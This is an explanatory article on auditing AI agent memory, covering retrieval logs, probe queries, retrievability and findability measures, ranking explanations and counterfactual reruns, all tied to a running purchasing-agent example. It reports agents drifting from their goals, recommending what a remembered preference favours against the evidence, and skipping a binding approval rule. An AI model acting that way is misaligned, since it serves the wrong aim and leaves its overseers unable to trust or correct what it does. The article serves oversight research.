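Systems that keep adjusting their embeddings in response to feedback would be even harder to monitor. Ashrafi and Roth simulated one that stored 50 film noir plots and 500 crime plots, with 98% of queries about crime. At each step, the simulation moved the vectors of documents similar to the query slightly closer to it. Searches for noir plots succeeded more than 80% of the time for about 1,500 steps, even though the noir vectors were already moving towards the crime plots. Success then fell below 10% within another 500 steps. Most agent memories don't change an entry's vector after indexing it, so this is a warning about a possible design.

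### From a changed ranking to a changed goal

An agent that misses the delivery-record rule once has made a mistake. To count as goal drift, the misses would have to continue and push its choices in the same direction across many tasks.

Learned credit seems the most likely cause of such drift, because the reward consistently favours some notes over others. If the purchasing agent earns a reward for each completed order, a note that makes it stop and check delivery records could lose credit while the cheapest-quote note gains it. Crowding isn't driven by a reward, but an agent that writes mostly about prices will gradually surround its other notes with notes about prices. An instruction that is loaded in full at every step, such as "find reliable suppliers", should limit both effects.

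This argument also requires the model to treat a retrieved note as a goal, and there is some evidence that models do. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents follow a user's remembered beliefs and preferences when they should follow the evidence. In one case, the user needs accurate summaries of finance reports, and the stored memory is that they generally prefer a model called Atlas because it is familiar and quick to set up. The evidence favours another model, Boreal, which preserves figures better and needs fewer corrections. The agent acknowledges Boreal's advantage with numbers but still recommends Atlas. Xiang and colleagues attribute such errors to the agent treating the memory as the user's "default goal" when it is only one piece of context.

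They also grouped the cases of this kind by what the memory system had retrieved. These are the results for Mem0 with the small language model Qwen3-8B:

| Retrieved text | Share of cases | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | 3.34% | 70.0% |
| Evidence and preference | 40.47% | 36.36% |
| Preference only | 51.51% | 6.49% |

One would expect this pattern if retrieval determined which aim the agent served, but the pattern does not prove that it did, because the researchers did not assign the retrieved text at random. The questions for which Mem0 found the evidence may have been easier, and the first row covers only about ten cases.

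A stronger model can often answer correctly despite the preference, but only if it also receives the evidence. With A-Mem, which retrieved both kinds of text every time in the Qwen3-8B tests, Qwen3-8B answered 25.91% of these questions correctly and DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 82.55%. With SuperMemory, which usually failed to retrieve the needed text in those tests, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered only 0.67% correctly. The two memory systems also store different text, so ranking may account for only part of the gap between them.

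*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that biased memories made every tested model use its tools worse, and that the effect was nearly as large when only a small fraction of the memories were biased. A small change in ranking that adds one or two biased memories to those retrieved might therefore change what an agent does. But this experiment varied the content of the memories, not their rank.

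Few experiments keep the stored text fixed and vary only retrieval. Feng and colleagues did this by building each store before asking any questions, then comparing ways of ranking its contents. They measured how accurately the agent answered questions about past conversations. Their results show that ranking alone can change what an agent gets right, but not whether it changes the agent's goals. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) does measure goals. In one experiment, which involves no memory search, an agent pursues profit for 15 steps. The researchers then rewrite its instructions to make cutting emissions the goal, and check whether it switches while its earlier messages remain in the context.

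No published experiment seems to have held the stored text fixed, changed the ranking and measured what the agent pursues. The claim that retrieval changes can cause goal drift is therefore a plausible inference from separate findings.

The missing experiment would not be difficult to run. Researchers could give two copies of the purchasing agent the same model, instructions and notes, but have one rank the notes with its initial credit values and the other with values learned over months of orders. They would then give both copies the same new orders and count how often each chose a cheap supplier over a reliable one. Swapping the credit values between the copies would show whether those values caused any difference.

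Such a control matters because agents also misuse text they receive. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash had all the evidence it needed and still failed 36 of 306 questions. Judging models attributed 16 of those failures to losing track of how the facts had changed. In the tests by Xiang and colleagues, 61% to 62% of the errors with Mem0, A-Mem and LightMem, another memory system, came after the system had retrieved the relevant memory. A deployed agent's behaviour may also change because its users have started giving it different tasks.

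Comparing stored text would not detect drift that comes from ranking. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes goal drift to biases that accumulate in memory, and proposes estimating this drift by comparing the memory's embedding with that of a reference copy. The two purchasing agents have identical notes, so the estimate would be zero however differently they chose their suppliers.

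## What does a log of retrieved entries show?

The two purchasing agents store identical notes, so reading the notes cannot explain why the agents choose different suppliers. A retrieval log might explain it, because it can record what each agent searched for, what the search returned and which text reached the model. The log's usefulness depends on how much of this the developers save.

### What a full record contains

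*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends logging six things for each retrieval: the query, the channel (such as keyword or embedding search), the index version, the results with their ranks, the subset that went into the context, and the state of the task at the time. A developer can then check whether the evidence an agent needed ever appeared, whether it came before the decision that depended on it, and whether a later search made up for an earlier miss.

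Explaining why the search picked those entries takes more detail, because so many steps affect the order.

| What to record | What it lets an auditor check |
|---|---|
| The query as finally worded, after any rewriting | Whether the search was about prices or only about Henderson |
| The versions of the embedding model and software, and all settings | Whether an update or a new age penalty changed the order |
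| A snapshot of the index, with the date and any learned credit values | Which entries were competing that day |
| Every candidate's scores, including those below the cut | Why a particular entry lost |
| The exact text placed in the context | Whether the model received the exception along with the rule |

In a log, a file path is a poor substitute for the inserted text, because someone may edit the file later. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical auditor investigating a procurement agent that approved a vendor under an outdated risk policy. The index held both the old policy and its replacement, and nobody had recorded which one the agent received. The paper's system logs the version of each document that an agent receives. It also keeps a hash of every version, which is a short code computed from the text. If anyone altered the text, the hash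 would no longer match.

Ideally the log would also show whether each entry was still in force, but many stores do not track this. Mullick and Tüzün (2026) found in *Knowing the Store* that the memory systems they tested omit or misstate whether a record is active, superseded or retracted.

### Why near misses matter

Suppose the log for "Henderson quote" lists only the eight chunks that the model received. An overseer can see that the rule about Dana is missing, but not what kept it out. The other candidates and their scores would narrow it down:

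- If the rule is not among the candidates at all, the query was too far from it.
- If it had a similarity of 0.45 and no matching words, the minimum score removed it.
- If it had a high relevance but a tiny final score, the age penalty pushed it down.
- If it ranked ninth, returning one more result would have been enough.

Near misses can also reveal crowding. If a rule ranks third in one month's searches, seventh in the next and fifteenth in the one after, an overseer can see its rank falling. A log of delivered entries would show only that the rule had stopped appearing.

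Some failures involve no search. If the model sends the quote without searching its memory, a log of searches contains nothing about that step. The overseer also needs a record of the agent's other actions to notice that the model sent a quote without searching first.

### When a replay gives a different answer

An auditor with a full record can rerun a logged query to check the log or to see what other settings would have returned. *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* reports that reruns can return identical results. The researchers fixed the random seeds, built each type of index five times from the same embeddings and ran the same queries. Every run returned the same documents in the same order, even with approximate indexes such as HNSW.

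The researchers added about 1,980 documents to an index of 7,920 and repeated 100 queries. On average, about 20% of the original top 50 results dropped out, and for one query 36% did. The new documents made up a fifth of the enlarged collection, so the average loss is roughly what one would expect if they were as relevant as the old ones. The documents that stayed in the top 50 kept their relative order. In OpenClaw that order could change, because a new note can change the keyword scores of the others.

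Sulpovar and colleagues found much less stability when they repeated 50 queries on a collection of 1,060 documents. An embedding search with an HNSW index returned varying sets of documents for 80% of the queries, while keyword search always returned the same set. The average Jaccard similarity was 0.611, which for two lists of ten means sharing seven or eight items. One of the researchers works for a company whose product offers an alternative to relying on vector search. The result does not contradict the earlier one, because HNSW uses randomness when it links vectors, so two indexes built from the same text can differ unless the software controls that randomness. An auditor should therefore save the index, since rebuilding it from the files may not reproduce it.

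If an auditor replays an OpenClaw search 30 days later without setting the clock back, the age penalty will also change the ranking, lowering dated notes relative to undated files. A language model that rewrites queries or re-ranks results may produce different output the second time. A replay is therefore better for testing a change in settings than for establishing what the agent received, which the saved text already shows.

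### What current products record

Products vary widely in how much they log, and the most useful records are often optional. GoodMem, a memory service for agents, logs a search only if the application requests it or an administrator sets a policy. According to GoodMem's *RetrieveMemory Query Logging*, each record includes the time, the requester, and edited copies of the request and response. These copies can contain the user's prompt and previews of the retrieved chunks, but GoodMem leaves out the full memory bodies to limit record size. Reading the logs requires direct access to the database. Logging is "best effort", so a search still goes ahead if logging fails, and a missing record does not prove that no search took place.

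Amazon's AgentCore Memory collects performance figures by default, which AWS's *Observability* lists as the number of calls, their latency and their errors. The logs it describes cover how the service extracts memories from conversations, not what it later retrieves. Developers have to switch on detailed traces and logs, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore generated observability data*. The traces in Kazulkin's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime* identify the memory, the user and the session, and give the time each operation took. These records can help developers find a slow or broken service, but an overseer could not tell from them whether the agent received an approval rule.

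OpenTelemetry, an open standard for software monitoring, gives developers common names for the fields in their logs. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* includes fields for the query, the retrieved documents with their scores, and the messages sent to the model. Its retrieval fields do not include the index version or the candidates that the search did not return.

*Memory*, from the monitoring company Latitude, describes a list for each memory record of every search that retrieved it and the query that matched, alongside a history of edits. This is closer to what an overseer needs, because they could open the rule about Dana and see that no search had returned it since March. They would still need to work out whether the agent had needed the rule in that time, and how close the rule came to being returned. The list is also only as complete as the data that developers send to Latitude.

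### Stored, delivered and used

Reading the store shows what the agent has saved, but a saved entry may never reach the model. A good log shows which entries reached it, though not whether they affected the agent's actions.

An alarming note in memory cannot yet have changed the agent's behaviour if no search has ever delivered it, and it may have no effect even if the model receives it at every step. Similarly, finding a safety rule in the log of delivered entries does not prove that the agent followed it.

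Xu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Delivered, Not Used*, examined the gap between delivery and use with a system called MemUse. It records each request at the point where it reaches the model, so it includes memories that the agent's software inserts but does not save in its own history. For each delivered entry, MemUse removes that entry's text from the request to see what else the agent had in its context. A judging model then reads the agent's later steps and rates five things:

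- whether the entry is relevant to the task;
- whether the evidence supports it;
- whether it adds anything new;
- whether it influenced an action;
- whether that action helped or did harm.

An agent may do what a memory recommends for other reasons, so the comparison with earlier context is essential. In an example from the judge's instructions, an agent receives an entry at step 6 that recommends a delay between a program's retries, and it adds the delay at step 7. If the agent had already planned the delay at step 4, the judge finds no influence. If it had only asked at step 4 whether a delay was needed, the influence is undetermined. If it had only displayed the code at step 4, the judge finds that the memory influenced the agent. A log of deliveries and actions from step 6 onwards would be identical in all three cases.

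### What happened in 8,000 coding runs

Xu and colleagues tested three memory systems, one of them in two configurations, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and worked through the problems in a fixed order. It attempted all 500 problems four times with each of the four configurations, for a total of 8,000 runs. The researchers also did 2,000 runs without memory.

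The systems deliver memories differently. MemGovern has a fixed library of cards about past software repairs, which the agent can search and open. When a new task starts, Mem0 adds matching memories from completed tasks. TencentDB Agent Memory inserts general working principles into every request, along with lists of notes that the agent can open in full.

| Configuration | Tasks solved | Entries judged | Relevant | Acted on | Helped |
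|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemGovern | 73.4% | 21,270 | 1,247 | 112 | 84 |
| Mem0, local and global memory | 72.7% | 46,553 | 571 | 121 | 86 |
| Mem0, local memory only | 72.8% | 47,071 | 571 | 160 | 108 |
| TencentDB | 72.7% | 57,300 | 4,118 | 321 | 143 |

Without memory, the agent solved 73.0% of the tasks. Every configuration with memory was within 0.4 percentage points of that, less than the variation between the four sets of runs without memory (71.8% to 75.0%). Memory raised the cost per task by 8.8% for MemGovern and 293.2% for TencentDB.

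Only about 4% of the judged entries were relevant, and the agent acted on about 0.4%. Depending on the configuration, it made no identifiable use of 51% to 80% of the relevant ones. Redundancy explains only part of this, because about half of the unused entries in MemGovern and Mem0, and 90% in TencentDB, contained something new to the agent. Some relevant entries were also very general. TencentDB's working principles counted as relevant in all 1,996 runs that received them, but the agent acted on them in only nine.

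When the agent did act on a memory, the judge found that it helped 421 times, did harm 16 times and made no difference 64 times. The judge could not determine the effect of the other 213 uses. About half of the memories that the agent acted on did not influence an action until after the step where they arrived, so a reviewer who checked only the agent's next action would miss them.

Task success was a poor measure of these effects. The agent still failed in 89 (23.2%) of the 383 runs in which a memory helped, and it succeeded in five of the 16 in which a memory did harm. In one of those five, the agent followed a note about a different bug to the wrong part of the code before it found the real fault. Most of the helpful uses were in tasks that the agent always solved without memory, which partly explains why success rates hardly changed.

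Logs like these can reveal harmful entries that a reader of the store would probably miss. The evidence contradicted only three of the 16 harmful entries, so checking the store for false statements would have missed most of them. One MemGovern card misled the agent on the same task in all four runs. It summarized a proposal to remove an optimization from the web framework Django, but the fix that Django's developers accepted kept the optimization and corrected its dates. An operator who saw the repeated harm could revise or delete the card.

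These figures come from coding advice, much of which an agent can safely ignore, but ignoring an approval rule may be the failure the overseer is looking for. MemUse would record the ignored rule as relevant but without influence, just as it would an unused tip. *MemoSync* (2026) describes an audit for coding agents with a separate verdict, "violated", for a memory that the agent should have followed but did not. In its example, a developer asks an agent to charge a test order, and the agent enters the amount as 12.5 despite having received a stored instruction. The audit flags the violation, the developer makes the instruction mandatory, and the agent then enters 1250 cents. The audit also marks whether each verdict rests on its own review or on what the agent reported using.

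### How reliable is the judge?

Xu and colleagues did not measure whether their judge, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, agrees with people. Software checked that the judge had opened all the evidence required for each verdict, but could not check whether the judge had interpreted that evidence correctly.

The checks sent back 949 of 15,271 assessments, 692 of them because the judge had not read everything it was supposed to. Of the 809 returned assessments whose first answer the software could read, only 17 had any rating changed. The first answers may have been mostly sound, or the judge may have tended to keep its first ratings.

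The judge also had each task's correct solution, which a reviewer of a working agent would not normally have. Some of MemGovern's cards came from earlier attempts to fix the benchmark's own problems, which probably made its memories look more useful than they would be on new work.

The finding that most delivered entries were irrelevant is more reliable than the counts of rare events. If the judge wrongly marked 0.1% of the 172,194 entries as influencing an action, that would add about 172 false cases, nearly a quarter of the 714 it reported. The judge may also have missed some entries that did influence an action, and finding out would require an experiment that changes what the model receives.

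### The costs of logging

Scores take up little space. If each of OpenClaw's two searches returns 200 candidates and each record takes 50 bytes, the two searches together add about 20 kilobytes to the log. A snapshot of 2,190 embeddings with 3,072 numbers each takes about 27 megabytes, so it makes sense to save one occasionally and record the changes in between. Delivered text adds up faster because software often sends the same entries again. MemUse recorded 109,059 deliveries, and 81% repeated text that the agent could still see. A log can avoid most of this duplication by storing each text once and referring to it by its hash.

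The most informative logs contain the most personal data, which makes privacy harder to protect. GoodMem warns that its logs can include users' prompts and retrieved text, and advises administrators to treat a policy of logging every search as security-sensitive. OpenTelemetry warns that queries and messages may contain sensitive information. If a user deletes a note about their health from the store, copies may remain in the log. If the log kept only a hash of the note, an auditor could confirm which version the agent received as long as a copy existed elsewhere, but once every copy was gone, nobody could read the text.

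Reviewing the log may take the most work. At five minutes each, the 15,271 assessments in the MemUse study would take a person about 1,270 hours. The judging model took 31.5 hours and 77,329 calls. It marked 16 deliveries as harmful and 198 as unresolved. A person could review those in about 18 hours, but would not find any harm the model had missed. If a reviewer also read a random sample of 300 of the remaining deliveries and found no harmful use, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 1%. That would still allow for nearly 150 missed cases, about nine times as many as the model marked as harmful.

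## How can an auditor test which entries will surface, and why?

A retrieval log covers only the searches an agent has already made. An operator who wants to know whether the agent will find the rule about Dana before it sends its next quote has to test this in advance with probe queries, which are searches made only to see what comes back. Anyone with the store, the index and the settings can run them easily, but it is much harder to choose queries that resemble the agent's future searches.

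### Counting how often each entry appears

Azzopardi and Vinay (2008), in *Retrievability*, argued that a search system's accuracy is not enough to describe it, because the system also shapes what people can see of a collection. They proposed measuring how easy each document is to retrieve. The score for document d is

r(d) = Σ o_q × f(k_dq, c)

The sum runs over a large set of queries, where o_q is the likelihood of query q, k_dq is the rank of d in the results for q, and c is the lowest rank the searcher will look at. In the simplest version, f is 1 if the document ranks at c or better and 0 otherwise. If every query also has a weight of 1, r(d) is the number of queries that return the document at rank c or better. An agent receives a fixed number of results, so for agent memory c is the k in top-k retrieval.

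Their companion paper from the same year, *Accessibility in Information Retrieval*, takes the idea from transport planning, where researchers count how many jobs or shops people can reach within a given travel time. It also gives a partial-credit version, where f is 1 divided by the rank (or by a power of the rank). An entry that ranks 1st, 4th and 12th for three queries scores 2 on the simple count with a cutoff of five, and 1 + 0.25 + 0.08 = 1.33 with partial credit. The simple count matches what the model receives, but partial credit gives earlier warning because it falls when an entry drops from first place to fourth, while the model is still receiving it.

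To sum up how unequal the scores are, researchers usually use the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. With N entries sorted from the least to the most retrieved, it is

G = Σ (2i − N − 1) × r(dᵢ) / (N × Σ r(dᵢ))

It is 0 if the search returns every entry equally often and approaches 1 if a few entries take nearly all the places.

Suppose the purchasing agent's store has five entries and each search returns two. An auditor runs ten probe queries, all about prices, and gets 20 results, counting repeats.

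| Entry | Times returned |
|---|---|
| "Check a supplier's delivery record before ordering." | 0 |
| "Marlow Paper closes for two weeks in August." | 1 |
| "Packaging prices usually rise in autumn." | 3 |
| "Brightline gave us 5% off for paying early." | 6 |
| "The cheapest quote has worked out well so far." | 10 |

The numerator is (−4 × 0) + (−2 × 1) + (0 × 3) + (2 × 6) + (4 × 10) = 50. The denominator is 5 × 20 = 100, so the Gini coefficient is 0.5. Someone reading these notes would probably take the first note as binding because it is the only instruction, but none of the ten searches returned it.

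The auditor learns this from the counts, because the Gini coefficient would still be 0.5 if the delivery-record rule and the cheapest-quote note swapped counts. The coefficient also depends on the set-up. With five entries and two results per search, it cannot exceed 0.6, so 0.5 is close to the maximum. In the year-old store of 2,190 chunks, 100 probes that return ten chunks each can return at most 1,000 different chunks. At least 1,190 chunks are therefore never returned, and the coefficient is at least 0.54. This makes the coefficient mainly useful for comparing results from the same store and probes before and after a change, such as a software update.

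### Which entries ought to appear

Unequal counts are not always a fault, since some entries are useful more often than others. Chang, Meng and Ganguly (2025), in *T-Retrievability*, point out that the usual measure can penalize a good search system for returning widely useful documents more often. They sorted 101,093 real Bing queries into 5,000 topics and measured inequality within each topic. Across all queries, a learned keyword method called SPLADE was the most equal of five systems, with a Gini coefficient of 0.39. When they averaged the topics' separate coefficients, it was the least equal of the five, at 0.31. An auditor could group probes by kind of task in the same way, so that a payments rule doesn't look neglected just because most of the probes are about travel.

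Sinha, Mall and Roy (2023), in *Findability*, use a related measure that is closer to what an overseer wants to know. It averages only over the queries for which a document is relevant, and gives credit of 1 divided by the document's rank if it makes the cutoff. If all ten probes come from orders the agent might place, the delivery-record rule is relevant to all of them but never makes the cutoff, so its findability is 0. If the note about August matters for only one order and came first for that order, its findability is 1, although its retrievability is low. On three standard collections, Sinha and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two measures, with coefficients from −0.13 to 0.04. An auditor who ranks entries by retrievability alone could therefore spend most of their time on notes that seldom matter.

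It is hard to decide which queries an entry is relevant to. The researchers avoided this by generating each document's queries from its own words. That is reasonable when someone is looking for a document they have seen before, but it would never produce "Henderson quote" from the rule about Dana. A person or a language model has to judge which tasks each rule covers.

### Building the probe queries

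If the auditor of the purchasing agent replaces two of the price queries with questions about late deliveries, the delivery-record rule might take the early-payment note's place in both results. The counts would then be 2, 1, 3, 4 and 10, and the Gini coefficient would fall to 0.4 even though the agent had not changed.

Sinha, Mall and Roy (2024), in *Exploring the Nexus Between Retrievability and Query Generation Strategies*, ran BM25 on the same 528,155 news articles with five sets of queries. The Gini coefficient was 0.31 for phrases taken from the articles by grammatical pattern, such as adjective plus noun, and 0.60 for real queries from a 2006 AOL search log. Individual articles' scores under artificial queries correlated only weakly with their scores under real ones, at 0.003 to 0.21 on this collection and at most 0.31 on two others. An auditor who used artificial queries would have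 picked out largely the wrong articles as hard to find. AOL's users were searching the whole web, so the mismatch might be smaller with the archive's own log. But an earlier study of a Dutch newspaper archive, which did use its own log, also found that real queries differed from artificial ones, partly because they contained many more names, and agents' searches are often built around names too.

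The best starting point is therefore the agent's past tasks, which a retrieval log can supply. In many systems the model writes the query, so the auditor should give the agent a task and let it choose the search words. They could give a copy of the agent the request "Send Henderson a quote for 40 chairs", block it from sending anything, and record what it searches for. If the rule about Dana applies and the agent doesn't search at all, that counts as a miss.

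Past tasks contain few examples of the situations where a mistake would do the most harm. To cover these, an auditor can list the rules in the store that look binding and write several situations for each, none of which must give the rule away. In MEMAUDIT, the benchmark that compared whole stores with search results, Ma and colleagues showed each task to a separate model that saw nothing else. Any task from which the model could work out the hidden fact was rejected or rewritten. An auditor could use the same check to catch a probe such as "Get the usual approval and send Henderson a quote", which supplies search words that a real user might leave out.

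The likelihood weights in r(d) can also hide rare situations. Suppose the weights add up to 1 and one task in a thousand is a payment to a new overseas account. A rule that surfaces for every such payment and nothing else scores 0.001, which in a list of thousands of entries looks the same as the 0 for a rule that never surfaces. The auditor should report these situations separately, without weighting them by how often they occur.

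The auditor also needs several wordings of each situation, because "Send Henderson a quote", "What would we charge Henderson for 40 chairs?" and "Henderson wants numbers by Friday" might lead the agent to search for different things. *Improving Content Retrievability in Search with Controllable Query Generation* (Penha, Palumbo and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained to write either narrow queries that name an item, such as part of a book's title, or broad ones that describe it, such as "fantasy book". At Spotify, where the researchers worked, most searches name something the user already knows. Suggesting broader queries to users made 12% of the items newly retrievable in the best case. For a stored rule, a language model could write narrow probes that ask about the rule and broad ones that only describe a task it covers. If the narrow probes retrieved the rule much more often than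 the broad ones, that would suggest the rule is easy to look up but unlikely to appear when the agent needs it.

The query's level of detail also matters. In some of the cases Ma and colleagues examined, an abstract query failed to retrieve evidence that the agent had recorded in concrete terms. For example, a search for "attitude to financial risk" may not return a note about an early loan repayment.

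The auditor should run the probes on a copy of the agent's memory, because searching can change the original. In OpenClaw, for example, a thousand test searches on the live store could affect which notes the background process promotes to `MEMORY.md`. With a copy, the auditor can also set the clock forward. If the rule about Dana surfaces today but not with the date set six months ahead, the age penalty will push it out of the results by then, and the operator has time to move it.

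Even if a rule surfaces in all 20 of its probes, and the probes are a fair sample of the situations it covers, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the agent will miss the rule in less than about 14% of those situations.

### Predicting which entries are hard to retrieve

Writing and running probes for thousands of entries takes time, so it would help to know in advance which ones may be hard to retrieve. *With Argus Eyes* (Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an item's embedding alone shows how hard it is to retrieve. The researchers sampled subjects from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and represented each by the first paragraph of its Wikipedia article. Each subject's queries came from other subjects that Wikidata links to it. For example, a search based on the article on Romanesque architecture should find a church built in that style.

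For each query, they placed the target in a pool of 800 items. The other 799 had no direct link to the query in Wikidata, so that the target would not be competing with obviously relevant items. The Retrieval Probability Score is the share of a target's queries that rank it in the top k:

RPS_k(x) = (related queries that rank x in the top k) / (all related queries for x)

A score of 0.2 means the search finds the item for one in five of the queries that should find it. Small pools inflate the score, because an item ranked at random would reach the top 50 of 100 half the time. The researchers found that results became stable with pools of about 400, and chose 800 to be safe.

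With k at 50, Contriever averaged about 0.11. Random ordering would score 50/800, or about 0.06, so Contriever did less than twice as well as chance. Some of these misses are reasonable, since a search for an architectural style need not return one particular church. Fifty results is also far more than most agents receive. But the scores varied widely between items, and low-scoring items tended to lie in the same regions of the embedding space.

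Taghavi and colleagues then trained small statistical models to predict an item's score from its embedding, without running any searches. For eight embedding models, the correlation between predicted and measured scores was between 0.64 and 0.78, which means the predictions explained roughly 40% to 60% of the variation. The predictors also sorted items into low, middle and high bands with an accuracy of 66% to 80%. These accuracy figures somewhat overstate performance because the bands were unequal in size. For Contriever, the predictor was right 79.5% of the time overall, but on average it identified only about half of the items in each band.

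The predictions were good enough to guide repairs. The researchers indexed extra versions of documents that included short explanations of the names the predictor had marked as hard to retrieve. On three sets of difficult questions, this raised one embedding model's nDCG@10 from 10.4 to 13.9 out of 100. Explaining the same number of randomly chosen names raised it only to 11.5, and explaining every name raised it to 12.6.

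All of this concerns encyclopedia subjects, not agent memories. A Wikipedia paragraph introduces one subject, whereas an agent's chunk may contain a rule, two prices and a reminder. The predictor must also be retrained for each embedding model. To build one for an agent, an operator would first have to measure many entries with probe queries, so the predictor would help only with entries saved later. If it gave a new approval rule a low score, the software could ask the user to reword the rule or put it in a file that loads in full.

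Rottach, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *From Topology to Retrieval*, found similar evidence by a different method. They took the 100 most and 100 least retrieved documents in each of 11 collections, for 27 embedding models, and described the shape of each document's neighbourhood (its 100 nearest documents). A classifier using these descriptions told the two groups apart 76% of the time in collections it had not been trained on, compared with 50% for guessing. It was more accurate than predictions based on the document's length or on how crowded its neighbourhood was. The task was easier than an auditor's because it left out every document between the two extremes.

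Both predictors estimate an average over many queries. An entry's rank depends on the query, but these results suggest that entries generally tend to rank high or low, and that this tendency is partly visible in the index. A rule with a good average can still fail to surface for a task where it matters.

### Finding the words that raised a score

An auditor can find an entry's exact rank for any query they think of by running the search. An explanation of that rank is useful if it helps someone fix a problem or predict the results of queries nobody has run.

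The most familiar kind of explanation estimates how much each word contributes to an entry's score. Chandna and Sen (2024), in *A Counterfactual Explanation Framework for Retrieval Models*, describe a popular version that approximates the search system's scores with a simple regression model. In a typical set-up, software makes many copies of the entry with different words missing, scores each copy against the query, and fits a weight to each word. Suppose the rule about Dana scores 0.45 for "Henderson quote". If copies without "price" score about 0.09 lower and copies without "Dana" score about the same, the auditor learns that the rule matches the query because of "price".

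The word weights are only an approximation, because an embedding model does not add up words one at a time. Removing "customer" and "price" together may lower the score by less than the two separate drops combined. The weights also do not predict rankings for new queries, except perhaps very similarly worded ones. For the query "who approves prices", for example, "Check" might matter far more.

Some methods try to approximate the whole ranking with something simpler. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (Park, Kim and Ko, 2025) describes two from earlier research. One looks for a keyword query that reproduces the embedding model's results, which shows roughly how the model interpreted the original query. If the keyword query for "Henderson quote" were "Henderson order delivery", the auditor could see that the search had not connected the request with prices. The other method trains a simple model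 on general properties such as word frequency and document length. Such explanations, like the biases toward short texts and early mentions that Fayyaz and colleagues measured, can apply to new queries, but they describe tendencies and will be wrong about many individual rankings.

### Edits that would change the rank

An auditor who finds a rule missing from the results usually wants to know what would bring it back. Chandna and Sen look for words to add to a document that a search has left out. For each query, they train a small classifier on word counts to distinguish the top results from other documents. They then look for small additions that would make the classifier place the document among the top results. Finally, they add these words to the document and rerun the real search.

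They tested this on three collections, with 500 pairs of a query and a missed document in each. On average, the added words improved the document's rank in about 70% of cases. For short passages ranked by the multi-vector model ColBERT, the figure was 75%, compared with 56% for adding the query words that the document lacked. But an improvement might mean moving from 80th place to 60th, which makes no difference to an agent that receives ten results. The method added between 8 and 19 words on average, which could double or triple the length of the nine-word rule about Dana.

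This is still the most practical kind of explanation for an operator who maintains a store. If the suggested words include "quote", the operator can change the rule to "Check with Dana before giving any customer a price or quote" and run the probes again. The classifier works for only one query, so it cannot predict how the edit will affect other queries. The operator has to test those, and should include probes for other rules, because an entry that ranks higher may push one of those rules out of the results.

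### Turning an embedding back into text

Another approach is to try to recover text from its embedding. A language model generates a text, compares its embedding with the target vector and revises the text to bring the two vectors closer. This is a security risk if the stored notes are private, because someone who steals only the index might be able to read them.

An auditor already has the entries, so recovering their text from their vectors is less useful, but the errors might be informative. If the vector for "Never ask before deleting a file" were decoded as "Always ask before deleting a file", the auditor would have reason to suspect that the embedding barely records the difference. Decoding could also help if a log contained the query's vector but not its words.

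Reconstructing the text from its vector would not explain a ranking, though. A good reconstruction shows that the vector contains the information, but not how much that information contributes to the similarity with a particular query. The tests described earlier found, for example, that some embeddings contain information about negation that ordinary scoring uses poorly. An auditor could therefore reconstruct a rule perfectly and still not know where it would rank for the query "Henderson quote".

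### Features that people can name

The numbers in an embedding have no labels, but researchers can sometimes break the embedding down into labeled parts. Park and colleagues did this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each embedding as a combination of a few features from a large set. Their set had 32 times as many features as the embedding had numbers, and as few as 32 were active for a typical text. A second part of the network rebuilds the embedding from the active features, and training makes the rebuilt version as close as possible to the original.

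They trained it on embeddings of about 8.8 million passages and half a million queries. For each feature, a language model read the passages that activated it most strongly and briefly described what they had in common. For example, a passage about prices in the 1960s activated features described as "Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960" and "Economic inflation definition and causes".

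The researchers then tested whether people could use these descriptions to predict rankings. Participants saw a query and two passages, along with each text's active features and their strengths, and chose the passage that the embedding model had ranked higher. They were right in 90% to 94% of cases, depending on how the researchers chose the pairs. The queries came from test sets that the researchers had not used to train the autoencoder. Of the methods described here, this one has the best evidence that its explanations help people predict rankings for new queries.

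In one set of pairs, the embedding model had put an irrelevant passage in its top 1,000 and left the relevant one out. Participants were right about these pairs 92% of the time. Anyone who picked the better answer would have been wrong, so it is less likely that participants were simply doing that. The study did not report how well people did without the descriptions, so it isn't clear how much of the accuracy came from them. In two of the three sets, one passage was in the top 1,000 and the other was not, which is a much coarser distinction than the one between tenth and eleventh place in an agent's search.

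The features also lose some information. Embeddings rebuilt from 32 active features missed about 19% of the variation in the originals. When the researchers searched with the rebuilt embeddings, a standard measure of how high the first correct result ranks fell from 0.411 to 0.328. With 128 active features, it rose to 0.371, but the features became harder to interpret. A language model asked to pick out the one passage that did not belong with a feature succeeded 76% of the time, down from 86% with 32 active features.

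*Tracing Query Expansion Effects through Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) applies the method to a newer Qwen embedding model and reports that the rebuilt embeddings largely keep the original search behaviour. It compares a query's features before and after words are added. An auditor could compare "Henderson quote" with "Henderson quote approval" in this way. If the longer query activates a feature for permission or sign-off that the rule about Dana also activates, that could explain the difference in rank, and the auditor can look for other binding rules that depend on the same feature.

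These studies used web passages and search-engine questions. In an agent's memory, two conflicting instructions may have almost the same similarity score, and the small difference in score could easily come from the part of the embedding that the features leave out. Both instructions might then have the same list of features, which would not explain why one ranks higher.

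## Can an action be traced to a single entry?

An auditor can know why an entry ranked highly without knowing whether it changed what the agent did. Suppose the purchasing agent received the note "The cheapest quote has worked out well so far" and then chose the cheapest supplier. It might have chosen that supplier anyway. MemUse's judge estimated influence by reading recorded runs. An auditor who can rerun the agent can test influence more directly by removing the note, repeating the step and seeing whether the choice changes.

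### Removing an entry and rerunning the step

*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a careful version of this test. Its software restores the agent to its recorded state just before an action and continues twice, once with the original memories and once with one memory altered. Both continuations use the same model, settings, tools and random seed. The software compares the next action in each, including the tool the agent chose and details such as the supplier or the amount. It then runs both continuations to the end and compares the outcomes.

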